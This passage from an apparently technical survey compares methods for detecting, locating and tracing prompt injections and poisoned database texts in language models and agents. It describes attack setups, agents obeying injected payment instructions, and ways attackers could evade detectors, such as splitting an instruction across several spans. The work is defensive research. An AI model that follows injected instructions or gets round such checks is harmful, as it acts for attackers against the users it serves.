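A random insertion point often splits an instruction between two passages, so five copies typically occupy about six passages. A method that returns five passages can therefore reach a recall of at most about 0.82, and AttnTrace comes close to that limit. Choosing passages at random would give a precision of about 0.05, so the gradient norm was practically useless on Llama.

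Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one copy of the planted passage leaves four others. Each copy then scores so low that clean passages can outrank it because of small fluctuations when they are deleted.

Single-span scoring, by contrast, gives each copy a high score, because each is enough to produce the wrong answer when it is the only passage in the context. The method matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because it runs the model on 100 words at a time instead of thousands. AttnTrace did slightly better on Llama, but the three methods were level on Qwen.

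TracLLM's extra computation helps more when the attacker plants fewer copies. Averaged over three sets of long documents, its recall with a single copy was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for single-span scoring. With three copies the figures were 0.89 and 0.84, and with five they were equal at 0.79. Single-span scoring also fails when no passage is sufficient by itself, as can happen when an attacker splits the text across several passages.

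Removing the five passages returned by each method nearly always stopped the attack. With three copies planted, TracLLM reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue, from 96% to 2% on a collection of long stories, and from 88% to 0% on meeting transcripts. For six differently worded attacks on MuSiQue, AttnTrace reduced success rates from 57–86% to 1–3%.

An attacker may plant more copies of a passage than an attribution method returns. To handle this, Wang and colleagues run TracLLM repeatedly, deleting five passages each time until the response changes. With ten copies of the planted passage on MuSiQue, this took 2.1 runs on average and lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

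In these tests, the planted instruction contains the wrong answer word for word, so an investigator could find it by searching the document for that answer. Attribution is more useful when the output does not repeat the attacker's text.

### Tracing an output from a closed model

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on closed models by using Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate. They gave it the context and each closed model's answer, then used its attention to choose five passages to remove. In one test, they planted three copies of an instruction in the context of MuSiQue questions. In another, they added three false documents per question to a database. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer before and after the passages were removed.

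| Model that answered | Recall, instructions | Attack success, instructions | Recall, false documents | Attack success, false documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 77% → 1% | 0.97 | 48% → 5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 60% → 0% | 0.97 | 42% → 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 82% → 1% | 0.99 | 70% → 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 51% → 0% | 0.99 | 76% → 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.88 | 59% → 3% | 0.93 | 42% → 6% |

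The surrogate traced the other models' answers almost as well as its own. The fall in attack success is stronger evidence, because it shows the closed models had depended on the passages Llama selected. But the task favours a surrogate, because any competent model can connect a wrong answer with the passage that contains it, even if it handles instructions differently from the model that gave the answer.

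A hidden review prompt in a scientific paper is harder to trace because a favourable review need not repeat any of the prompt's words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word paper containing such a prompt, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. With Llama-3.1-8B again as the surrogate, AttnTrace took 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the 100-word passage containing the prompt. This test covered only one paper and does not establish that the prompt caused the recommendation, since GPT-4o rated the papers in an experiment by Collu and colleagues highly even without a hidden prompt. To test whether the prompt mattered, an investigator would still have to delete the passage and generate several new reviews.

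Surrogates may also help explain what agents do. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses gradients from small open models to trace an agent's action to items in its history, without access to the model that acted. The method contrasts the action with an alternative that depends on the investigator's question, then weights the gradients by their relevance to that question. Ranking the items takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A system that combines several such rankings identified the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model on the same task. Gradients can therefore be informative with the right contrast, even though the plain gradient norm did poorly on MuSiQue.

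### False facts in a database

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database and gives the model the most relevant texts. Knowledge corruption attacks these systems with false statements instead of instructions, so attribution has to find text that an instruction detector would miss.

The Pennsylvania State group tested this with three databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They planted five false documents for each question and retrieved 50 texts to answer it. AttnTrace identified the false documents with a precision of 0.89 to 0.96. Precision was 0.78 to 0.89 for TracLLM, 0.74 to 0.87 for single-span scoring, and 0.24 to 0.34 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out again scored low because of repetition, since each false document was generally enough to produce the wrong answer.

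Removing the documents that TracLLM found did not always eliminate the wrong answer. On one database, with three false documents planted per question, removal reduced how often the model gave the wrong answer from 68% to 19%. Most of what remained was ordinary error, since the model gave the same wrong answer 17% of the time when no false documents were planted.

RAGOrigin, presented in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), is designed for such databases and does even better. It first narrows the database to a few dozen candidate texts. It then combines several measures of each text's responsibility for the wrong answer and sets a threshold based on the scores, so the investigator doesn't have to choose beforehand how many texts to return. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, its precision was 0.97 to 0.99 and it took about four seconds, roughly half to two-thirds of AttnTrace's time. It also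 matched or slightly outperformed AttnTrace on repeated instructions in long documents. However, it scores each text independently, which makes it weaker against texts that work together.

The false text need not come from an attacker. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews drew on a Reddit joke when it suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Wang and colleagues applied TracLLM to 303 comments from the discussion, using Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate, and it returned only the comment containing the joke.

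Traceback has worked much less well on backdoored code completions. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tested AttnTrace and ContextCite on them, and both missed about 58% to 99% of what they should have found. In the document tests, the planted text states or requests the answer, whereas a backdoor trigger may have no visible connection to the output.

### Marking the injected words

Even a correct 100-word passage may contain mostly innocent text. PromptLocate, by Jia and colleagues, tries to mark the injected words themselves. It doesn't use the model's response, so it needs no access to the model under attack. It has three steps:

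1. **Split the text.** Within each sentence, PromptLocate compares the embeddings of neighbouring words and starts a new segment wherever their similarity falls below a threshold.
2. **Find the instructions.** A detector examines the opening segment, then longer and longer stretches from the start of the text. The segment that first makes a stretch look contaminated is marked and set aside. The search repeats until the rest looks clean.
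3. **Find the attacker's data.** PromptLocate looks between the marked segments and after the last one for segments that fit badly with what follows.

A binary search makes the second step faster than testing every stretch would. The detector is a version of DataSentinel that Jia and colleagues trained on fragments as well as whole documents. DataSentinel gives a language model a secret string to repeat, followed by the suspect text. If the model does not repeat the string, the text has probably diverted it. The detector still missed 63% of contaminated segments when given them one at a time, but instructions are easier to recognise when the preceding text is included.

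The third step uses a small language model, GPT-2, to calculate

score = log P(later text | task, clean text so far) − log P(later text | task, clean text so far, doubtful segments)

A positive score means the doubtful segments make the later text less likely, as a change of subject would. This form of ablation measures the effect on the rest of the document instead of the response. PromptLocate marks the shortest run of segments that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the detector classifies as clean.

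Jia and colleagues compared PromptLocate with single-span, leave-one-out and Shapley scores computed on the same segments. They tested seven attacks on seven tasks, such as summarising a text or classifying its sentiment. Each attack was meant to make the model perform one of the same seven tasks on other data. The text PromptLocate flagged had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.94 to 0.98 with the true injection, compared with 0.21 to 0.78 for the attribution methods. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, PromptLocate scored 0.81 to 0.96, but the attribution methods could not be run because GPT-4o's token probabilities were unavailable.

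The third step matters mainly for complete recovery. Without it, the overlap against one attack fell from 0.97 to 0.89. Using whole sentences instead of similarity-based segments barely changed the overlap, which was 0.96. Removing the marked text usually let the model do the user's task again. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 94% on clean text, 40% under attack and 88% after the marked text was removed.

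### Why the two groups disagree

Jia and colleagues conclude that attribution methods struggle to locate injections. Wang and colleagues instead found a problem with PromptLocate. When they ran it on each text in the MuSiQue contexts, on average 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean. The two groups' tests differed in almost every respect.

| | MuSiQue tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace | Main PromptLocate tests |
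| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of input | About 11,000 words | 76 and 356 words in two examples |
| Unit scored | 100-word passage | Segment of about 11 words |
| Copies of the injection | Usually three or five | One |
| What an attribution method returns | Five highest-scoring passages | One segment, or all above a threshold |
| Starting point | A response already known to be bad | Any contaminated input |

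**Span size and quotas.** One of the two rules Jia and colleagues used to turn attribution scores into an answer returned only the highest-scoring segment. If an injection fills three equal segments, correctly returning one of them gives a recall of 0.33 and an overlap of 0.50. Against the NeuralExec attack, this rule had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 and a recall of 0.62 or 0.63. Attribution found the injection almost every time, and most of the loss came from returning too little of it.

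The quota explains the other results less well. Against a plain injected instruction, precision was 0.30 to 0.33, so the top segment usually came from clean text. AttnTrace still worked with smaller spans. When Wang and colleagues divided MuSiQue into sentences instead of passages, removing the five sentences AttnTrace selected lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. Jia and colleagues did not test AttnTrace or TracLLM, so their results concern the simpler ablation methods.

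**Thresholds.** The other rule returned every segment that scored above a fixed threshold. This raised the overlap against the plain instruction from 0.26 to 0.57 for single-span scoring, but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.23 for Shapley values. Jia and colleagues chose each threshold using only examples where the attacker's task was sentiment classification. The thresholds may not suit other tasks, because a probability that is high for a summary may be low for a one-word label. They write that they chose the threshold with the lowest similarity to the true injection, but presumably meant the highest.

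Leave-one-out recovered, as expected, when there was one planted copy instead of five. Under the single-segment rule, it matched or beat single-span scoring against six of the seven attacks and was 0.01 behind on the other. Its failure on MuSiQue was therefore largely due to the repeated planting. But repetition does not explain why attribution in general did better in the long documents, since TracLLM's recall was highest with a single copy.

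**Attacks that had no effect.** Jia and colleagues included injections that the model ignored, and they acknowledge that attribution is less informative in these cases. Under the plain attack, the model's average score on the attacker's tasks was 0.28, compared with 0.58 when it received those tasks directly. If a response comes from the user's data, an attribution method that points to that data is correct, but the overlap measure counts it as an error. Some of attribution's errors on short segments are still genuine, since the top segment's precision was only 0.50 to 0.55 under an attack called Universal, which the model often obeyed, with a score of 0.47.

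**Context length.** Length mainly explains PromptLocate's poor result on MuSiQue, probably because nearly all of the passages were clean. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that its detector failed because it had not learned from long texts, but they applied PromptLocate to each text separately, and a 100-word passage is within the range of its usual inputs. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, 1,093 tokens are about 7.5% of an 11,000-word context. If PromptLocate wrongly marked 7.5% of the clean words in a 100-word text that was half injection, it would add only about four words to the fifty it should find. In a document that is 99% clean, the same error rate would produce far more false marks than true ones.

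PromptLocate assumes that its input is already known to contain an injection. That was true in its own tests, but false for most passages in a MuSiQue context.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) note in *MINE* that earlier work mostly tested injections in contexts of 100 to 300 words. They expanded 694 such contexts to an average of 4,032 words, keeping the same questions and answers, and found that existing defences lost accuracy or security as the text grew.

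### Choosing passages before looking for instructions

Attribution can narrow a long context to a few passages for a detector to examine. Wang and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue by giving detectors the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. DataSentinel flagged every clean context when it read the whole text, but only 6% when it read the selected passages, though it then missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack. Against the simplest attack, AttentionTracker's false positive rate fell from 13% to 6% and its false negative rate from 64% to 21%.

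Dividing a document into fixed passages can cut an instruction in two and leave the detector with only half of it. To avoid this, *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) slides a small window along the text, finds where the response's attention is highest, and keeps the words around that point. It repeats this to collect several separate stretches. A second language model then reads the stretches along with the user's task, the response and a list of rules, such as one that permits instructions the task requires. If it finds an injection, it also quotes the suspected instruction. AgentWatcher needs only one forward pass to obtain the attention weights, while AttnTrace's repeated sampling takes 10 to 20 seconds, which is too slow for many live systems.

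On six collections of long documents, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of two kinds of injection to 6% or less, with almost no loss of performance on clean inputs. The largest effect was on summaries of government reports, where the rates fell from 86% and 89% to 6% and 0%. When applied to the full reports, DataSentinel also stopped most attacks, but the quality score for summaries of clean reports fell from 0.31 to 0.07. PIGuard kept that score at 0.31 but let 80% and 75% of the attacks succeed.

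## Can attention reveal an injection before the model answers?

AttnTrace and AgentWatcher start from a response the model has already written. But a language model computes attention over the whole prompt before it writes its first word, in a stage called prefill. If an injection changes the attention weights in a recognisable way, a detector could stop the model before it answers, with almost no extra computation.

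### How Attention Tracker works

The last token of the prompt matters most here because the model predicts the first word of its response from that position. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that in some heads this token normally gives much of its attention to the user's instruction. When the data contain an injected instruction, the attention in those heads shifts to it. They call this shift the distraction effect, and it was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

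Only a few heads behave this way, so the method first has to find them:

1. Give the model a trivial instruction together with 30 random sentences, once as they are and once with a simple injected instruction added to each.
2. For each head, add up the attention that the last token gives to the user's instruction.
3. Keep the head if μ_clean − 4σ_clean > μ_attack + 4σ_attack, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that total.
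4. For a new input, average the total over the heads that remain. This average is the focus score, and an input that scores below a threshold counts as an injection.

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention on clean inputs and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The two sides of the inequality are then 0.48 and 0.36, so the head qualifies as "important". If both standard deviations were twice as large, the sides would be 0.36 and 0.52, and the head would not qualify.

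In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. On one benchmark, those heads gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for an average over all heads. A slightly stricter rule kept only 0.1% of the heads, and the AUROC fell to 0.87.

Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Hung and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of simple language tasks, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection of short prompts from the company deepset. They selected the heads using the 30 random sentences each time, so the method appeared to need no examples of the attacks it had to detect. They also reported that the length of the data had little effect on the focus score.

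### A perfect ranking that misses most injections

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker on OpenPromptInjection and on MMLU-PI, which they built from multiple-choice exam questions. Its AUROC was 1.00 on both. It made no errors on OpenPromptInjection, but on MMLU-PI it missed 69% of the injections and raised no false alarms.

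Both results can be true because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a made-up example, every clean input has a focus score between 0.80 and 0.90. Of ten injected inputs, three score below 0.50 and the other seven between 0.60 and 0.75. Every injected input scores below every clean one, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0.55, which may have worked well on some other benchmark, misses seven of the ten. A threshold of 0.78 would catch them all, but the defender can't know that without labelled examples from the new kind of input.

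By contrast, PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, flagged 89% of the clean samples in the same tests, although its AUROC on OpenPromptInjection was 0.92.

In Zou and colleagues' tests of PIShield, Attention Tracker flagged no clean inputs on four collections of short texts but missed 53% to 100% of the injections. On two collections of long documents, it missed no injections but flagged 98% and 99% of the clean inputs. The threshold was too low for short texts and too high for long ones. This casts doubt on the claim that length matters little, at least for documents of thousands of words. A longer document has more tokens competing for attention, so the instruction's share probably falls even without an attack. Wang and colleagues set the threshold differently and got far fewer false alarms on MuSiQue, one of the two long collections.

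### Agents and long tool results

Injections are harder still to detect in an agent's input, because they sit inside structured tool output, such as a list of bank transactions. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker on this kind of input with the same five models that Hung and colleagues used. AgentDojo simulates agents that work for a user in several steps, InjecAgent covers single tool calls, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant.

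They also tried a replacement called AttnDA, which keeps the focus scores of all heads separate and learns a weight for each. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the weight of a head is

w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (σ²_attack + σ²_clean)

and the detector's score is the weighted sum of the focus scores. Attention Tracker in effect gives a few heads a weight of one and the rest zero. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means that the heads or weights came from random sentences, as in the original method, and "matched" means that they came from a separate part of the same benchmark.

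| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original heads transfer fairly well to emails, less well to single tool calls, and hardly at all to AgentDojo, where their AUROC of 0.57 is close to chance. No threshold can reliably separate clean from attacked inputs on AgentDojo, because their scores overlap. For the other benchmarks, Kawasaki and Lee report only AUROC, so how well a threshold would transfer remains unmeasured.

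Choosing new heads from AgentDojo barely helped Attention Tracker, and the learned weights suggest why. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention on attacked AgentDojo inputs than on clean ones. Attention Tracker uses only heads in which that share falls, so it discards these, while AttnDA can use them.

The trained classifier is therefore an improvement when the defender has examples from the same kind of agent. Without them, it has much the same problem. AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on any of the other three benchmarks. The AgentDojo figures also come from only 51 samples, split between training and testing, because longer runs did not fit in memory. Standard software for reading attention weights stores a full table of token pairs for every head, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt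 of 2,048 tokens. Both detectors use only the last row of each table, so a better implementation could avoid most of the extra memory use.

### Reading internal representations instead

PIShield uses a language model's residual stream instead of its attention weights. It runs the suspect document through the model, takes the last token's residual-stream vector at one intermediate layer, and uses a linear classifier to predict whether the document contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted, and chose the layer that worked best on held-out examples.

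PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean inputs and missed 1.4% of injections on average. Both error rates were at most 2% on the long documents where Attention Tracker failed. One check took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.75 for DataSentinel. The method failed at every layer of a Llama model that had not been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation that a model trained to obey instructions also represents whether a text contains one.

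But PIShield takes only the document as input, not the user's task. Recipes and installation guides contain instructions too, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may cause false alarms. *AlignSentinel* (2026) addresses this with a classifier that sorts text into three categories: no instruction, an instruction compatible with the higher-priority one, and an instruction that conflicts with it. The classifier's features are the attention weights between each token of the input and each token of the higher-priority instruction.

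### Present or obeyed?

An injection may be present and have no effect. A detector that rejects every contaminated document then blocks work that the model would have done correctly. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector that tries to tell the two cases apart during prefill. For each head, it computes

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

where S_ins and S_data are the attention that the last token gives to the developer's instruction and to the data. BASIS feeds these ratios to two linear classifiers. One estimates whether an injection is present, and the other, trained only on attacked inputs, estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are high.

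In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts under a plain prompt, and 178 of 500 injections succeeded. Attention Tracker rejected all 500. BASIS rejected about 170 of the 178 that would have succeeded and about 40 of the 322 that would have failed. Across four tasks and six models, BASIS rejected an average of 93% of the injections that would have succeeded and 18% of those that would have failed. On translation, the hardest task, it rejected 31% of those that would have failed.

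The presence score poorly predicted which injections the model would follow. Its AUROC on attacked inputs was 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the classifier trained to predict success. In Qwen3-8B, the presence classifier used about ten heads and the success classifier used 100 to 300, with little overlap. But the two-stage design adds almost nothing. A single classifier trained to predict success on clean and attacked inputs together also reached 0.95 and rejected 19% of the harmless injections. The gain comes from training on whether the model followed each injection, and the defender has to run the attacks on the model first to get those labels.

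In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared versions of Attention Tracker and PIShield on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks on each and 1,000 clean inputs. They calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks.

| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
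| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Their explanation is that a blatant injection is easy both to recognise and to refuse, while a subtle one may produce a weaker sign of recognition but affect the response more. If so, PIShield would work best against the attacks that matter least, because the model can easily refuse them. They had to adapt both methods, including by giving PIShield the task and the document together, so the figures don't apply directly to the original detector.

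The successful and failed attacks also used different text, so wording could account for some of the gap. Gupta and Tembey had strengthened some failed attacks with a standard addition until they worked. These strengthened attacks made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's gap was just as large. The addition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

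The BASIS experiments do not fit this pattern, because Attention Tracker detected injections almost perfectly even under prompts so robust that no injection succeeded. Those attacks used a few templates in four fixed tasks, which may have made every injection easy to detect. On more varied attacks, a low focus score seems to be better evidence than a high PIShield score that the model is about to follow the injected instruction.

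### Does the visible signal drive the action?

All of these results are correlations. Testing whether an internal signal controls what the model does requires changing the signal and seeing whether the action changes. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) does this for a signal it calls source role, which is whether a command is an instruction the user has authorised or just part of the data.

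In one experiment, the same command appeared in some prompts as a request and in others as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A linear classifier on the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.92, even when the link between role and quotation marks was reversed between training and test prompts. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

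They then took pairs of prompts, one that called for a weather tool and one for a calculator. At the last token before the model's choice, they took the internal state's component along the direction that separates instructions from data and replaced it with the other prompt's. Up to layer 16 the swap never changed the chosen tool, even though the role was already readable at some of those layers. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while swapping everything except that component did so in only 4% to 7%.

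The later effect is hard to interpret as an effect of role alone. Both prompts in each pair were authorised requests, so a pure role signal should have been nearly the same in both. If exchanging this component changes which tool the model picks, the component probably carries other information by that depth. Yu and colleagues describe the test as measuring sensitivity to a direction, not as isolating role.

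Their tests on real attack runs support this caution. Attacks succeeded on 34.6% of injected tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and damping the role direction left that rate almost unchanged, even though instructions and data can be told apart along it. Editing a different direction, found by comparing runs where the model obeyed the injection with runs where it resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

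The edit's effect also depended on its location. In a separate set of 96 runs on Qwen, attacks succeeded 84% of the time without an edit. Editing the state at the last token before the action reduced this to 31%, editing the injection's own tokens reduced it to 28%, and editing a random token left it at 83%. Yet role was easier to read at the last token (an AUROC of 0.97) than in the injected span (0.84), so an edit may not work best where the signal is clearest.

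A model can also recognize an injection without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on 634 agent turns in which a classifier had correctly detected an injection from the model's internal state. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action. An alert from an internal detector, like the trigger features that Antoun and colleagues found, shows only that the model has registered the text.

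### Alerts in a million documents

Suppose a service reads a million documents and 100 of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents produces

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alerts
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alerts

or 10,094 alerts in total. Fewer than one in a hundred is real. With PIShield's average error rates, there would be about 99 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, or one real alert in 52. For half of the alerts to be real at a 95% detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,500.

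The published tests are too small to show whether any detector meets that standard. The two benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used contain 900 clean samples between them. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alerts in a million documents.

An alert at this stage is therefore better used to trigger a second check that uses more compute than to block a document or call in a person. If the second check also wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 100 of the 9,999 false alerts would remain. In practice the errors are likely to coincide, since a manual full of legitimate commands could set off any detector that responds to instructions.

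### What the detectors locate

None of these detectors returns the location of the injected text. Attention Tracker measures how much attention the user's instruction has lost, without recording which words gained it. Hung and colleagues show examples in which the important heads concentrate on the injected instruction, so the same weights might help to mark it, but they did not measure how accurately. BASIS adds up attention over the entire data section, whose boundaries the developer must specify in advance. *AlignSentinel* starts with features for individual tokens but pools them into one decision about the whole input. Yu and colleagues edited the injected span successfully because they already knew where it was.

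If the defender runs PIShield separately on each document or tool result, an alert narrows the search to one item. To find the injected sentence, the defender can pass that item to a localization method such as PromptLocate, or let the model respond in isolation and trace the response. The defender can also reverse the order by using AttnTrace to select a few passages for a detector to check, but AttnTrace also requires a model response.

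## Can an agent use attribution to stop an injected action?

An agent's tool call is convenient to attribute because it is short and definite, and the software that runs the agent can hold it back until a check finishes. An injection also does most of its damage when the agent sends a message, moves money or deletes a file. A defence can therefore let the agent read whatever it needs, and work out what led to a call only when the agent proposes one of these high-stakes actions.

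### Weighing an email against the request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of untrusted text. In ordinary use, they argue, the request accounts for most high-stakes calls. In a successful injection, the request loses its influence and one untrusted span dominates. CausalArmor needs a list of high-stakes tools and an input that keeps the request separate from the tool results. Each tool result counts as one span. When the agent proposes a call from the list, the procedure has five steps:

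1. Compute the leave-one-out score of the request and of every tool result, using log-probabilities, and divide each score by the number of tokens in the call.
2. Flag every tool result whose score exceeds the request's score minus a margin τ.
3. Have a language model rewrite the flagged results, removing instructions and keeping relevant facts. This model also gets the user's request and a description of the tool that the agent was about to call.
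4. Replace the agent's own messages after the first flagged result, including its reasoning, with a placeholder.
5. Let the agent choose its action again.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and the agent proposes a payment in a call of 20 tokens. Removing the user's request lowers the call's log-probability by 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which makes the payment about a third less likely. Removing one of the emails lowers it by 12 nats, which makes the payment about 160,000 times less likely. Dividing by the 20 tokens gives normalised scores of 0.02 for the request and 0.6 for the email. Because the email's score is much higher than the request's, CausalArmor flags the email.

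By default τ is zero, so CausalArmor flags only results that outscore the request. Dividing the scores by the call's length makes no difference at this setting, because it shrinks both by the same factor. It does matter at other values of τ, since a τ of 0.1 corresponds to 2 nats for a 20-token call and 10 nats for a 100-token call. As τ grows, CausalArmor cleans more of the tool results, and eventually all of them.

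A low score for the request is not enough to raise an alarm. An agent can propose a strange call because it has misunderstood the task, and in that case the tool results may also have little influence.

One of the banking tests shows why the fourth step is necessary. The user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice about a rent increase. An attacker had added text that presented a payment to the attacker as a condition for seeing the whole notice. Even after the defence removed this text, the agent's earlier reasoning still described the payment as necessary, and the agent paid the attacker. When the defence also masked that reasoning, the agent updated the rent payment instead. Across all the tests, masking lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

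Closed models rarely expose the necessary probabilities, so Kim and colleagues computed the scores with a surrogate, Gemma 3 12B, which can process all the shortened inputs in one batch. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, surrogates with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction over several spans to keep each score low.

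### A safety bound with two assumptions

Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task of *T* steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^(−(β + γ))

*M* is the number of malicious high-stakes actions open to the agent, and β and γ come from two assumptions about the input after cleaning:

- If the cleaned spans were removed altogether, the agent would prefer the action the user wants to every malicious action, by a log-probability gap of at least β > 0.
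- The cleaned spans themselves support the wanted action more than any malicious one, by at least γ > 0.

Together, the assumptions put the wanted action ahead of each malicious action by at least β + γ. Since no probability exceeds 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most e^(−(β + γ)) at each step. Summing these probabilities over the *M* malicious actions and *T* steps gives the bound. For a task of 20 steps with ten malicious actions, a total margin of 10 limits the risk to 0.9%. A margin of 5 gives a bound of 1.35, which doesn't limit the risk because it is above 1.

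The proof assumes that cleaning has already worked. It does not show that the leave-one-out scores will flag the injected text, or that the language model will remove the instruction and keep the facts. τ does not appear in the bound. Kim and colleagues support the first assumption by pointing out that agents complete most tasks when there is no attack, and the second by showing that the influence of injected spans falls sharply after cleaning. Neither observation measures β or γ for every malicious action.

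*M* is also hard to define. Kim and colleagues count malicious tools, but a payment to an attacker uses the same tool as a payment to a friend. If *M* counts complete calls instead, each possible combination of account number and amount counts separately, and the bound is useless unless the margin is very large.

### Running the agent again

Another way to test a call is to change the input, run the agent again and see whether it still proposes the call. This needs no probabilities, so the test can use the agent's own model even if that model is closed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an early example, replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, keeps the tool results, and records which calls the agent makes. If the real run proposes a similar call, *MELON* raises an alarm, because the agent would apparently have made that call whatever the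 user asked for.

MELON compares each call in the real run with every call recorded so far in the second run. The second run often reaches the attacker's task sooner because it doesn't have the user's task to do first, so comparing only the current step could miss the match. But a tool call in the second run is not enough to raise an alarm, since the agent in the real run may have ignored the injection.

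In the payment example, MELON would check whether the agent still pays when the request is removed. The request's score of 0.02 in CausalArmor measures much the same thing on a continuous scale. CausalArmor also scores the email, and that score identifies the text to clean.

AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keeps the user's request and changes the tool results. They define the control effect of the tool results on a proposed call *c* as

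CE(c) = log P(c | original results) − log P(c | results without their power to direct the agent)

This resembles a leave-one-out score, except that the facts remain in the input. Nobody can separate facts from commands perfectly, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison, again without using probabilities:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results to weaken any commands. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and direct address into reported statements. "You should send the report", for example, becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
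2. The agent gets the same request and the same record of its own actions, but with the weakened results, and proposes its next calls.
3. Each call from the real run survives if the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool, the call fails.
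4. AttriGuard blocks the calls that fail and returns a warning to the agent, which then continues with the original, unweakened results.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice, and a contacts tool supplies her account number. The weakened result still contains the number, so the agent should propose the same payment in the second run. If an email instead tells the agent to pay a stranger, the agent sees only a report of that instruction in the second run, so it is less likely to obey.

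He and colleagues keep the weakened text out of the real run because the rewriting can damage useful details. GPT-4.1-mini completed 62% of clean tasks when it worked from the weakened text alone, compared with 71% under the normal procedure. Gentler rewriting, which only converted structured data into sentences, raised clean completion to 76% but let 12% of attacks succeed.

### Following an injection across turns

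An injected instruction may enter through one tool result and affect a call several steps later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, therefore run checks whenever a tool returns something. AgentSentry compares four versions of the same moment:

| | Original tool content | Cleaned tool content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | What does the agent propose? | Does the same proposal survive? |
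| Fixed probe | What would the content make the agent do? | Does that action disappear? |

The probe replaces the user's request with a question about whether the tool content tries to direct the agent. The agent quotes any passages that do and gives the action they would lead to. Cleaning removes only the quoted passages. AgentSentry executes nothing during these tests. Because it can reuse earlier outputs, testing four versions can take fewer than four new model calls.

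Two of the resulting scores decide most cases. With one run of each version, they are

S_L = [proposal appears with request and original content] − [proposal appears with request and cleaned content]

S_M = [probe's action appears with original content] − [probe's action appears with cleaned content]

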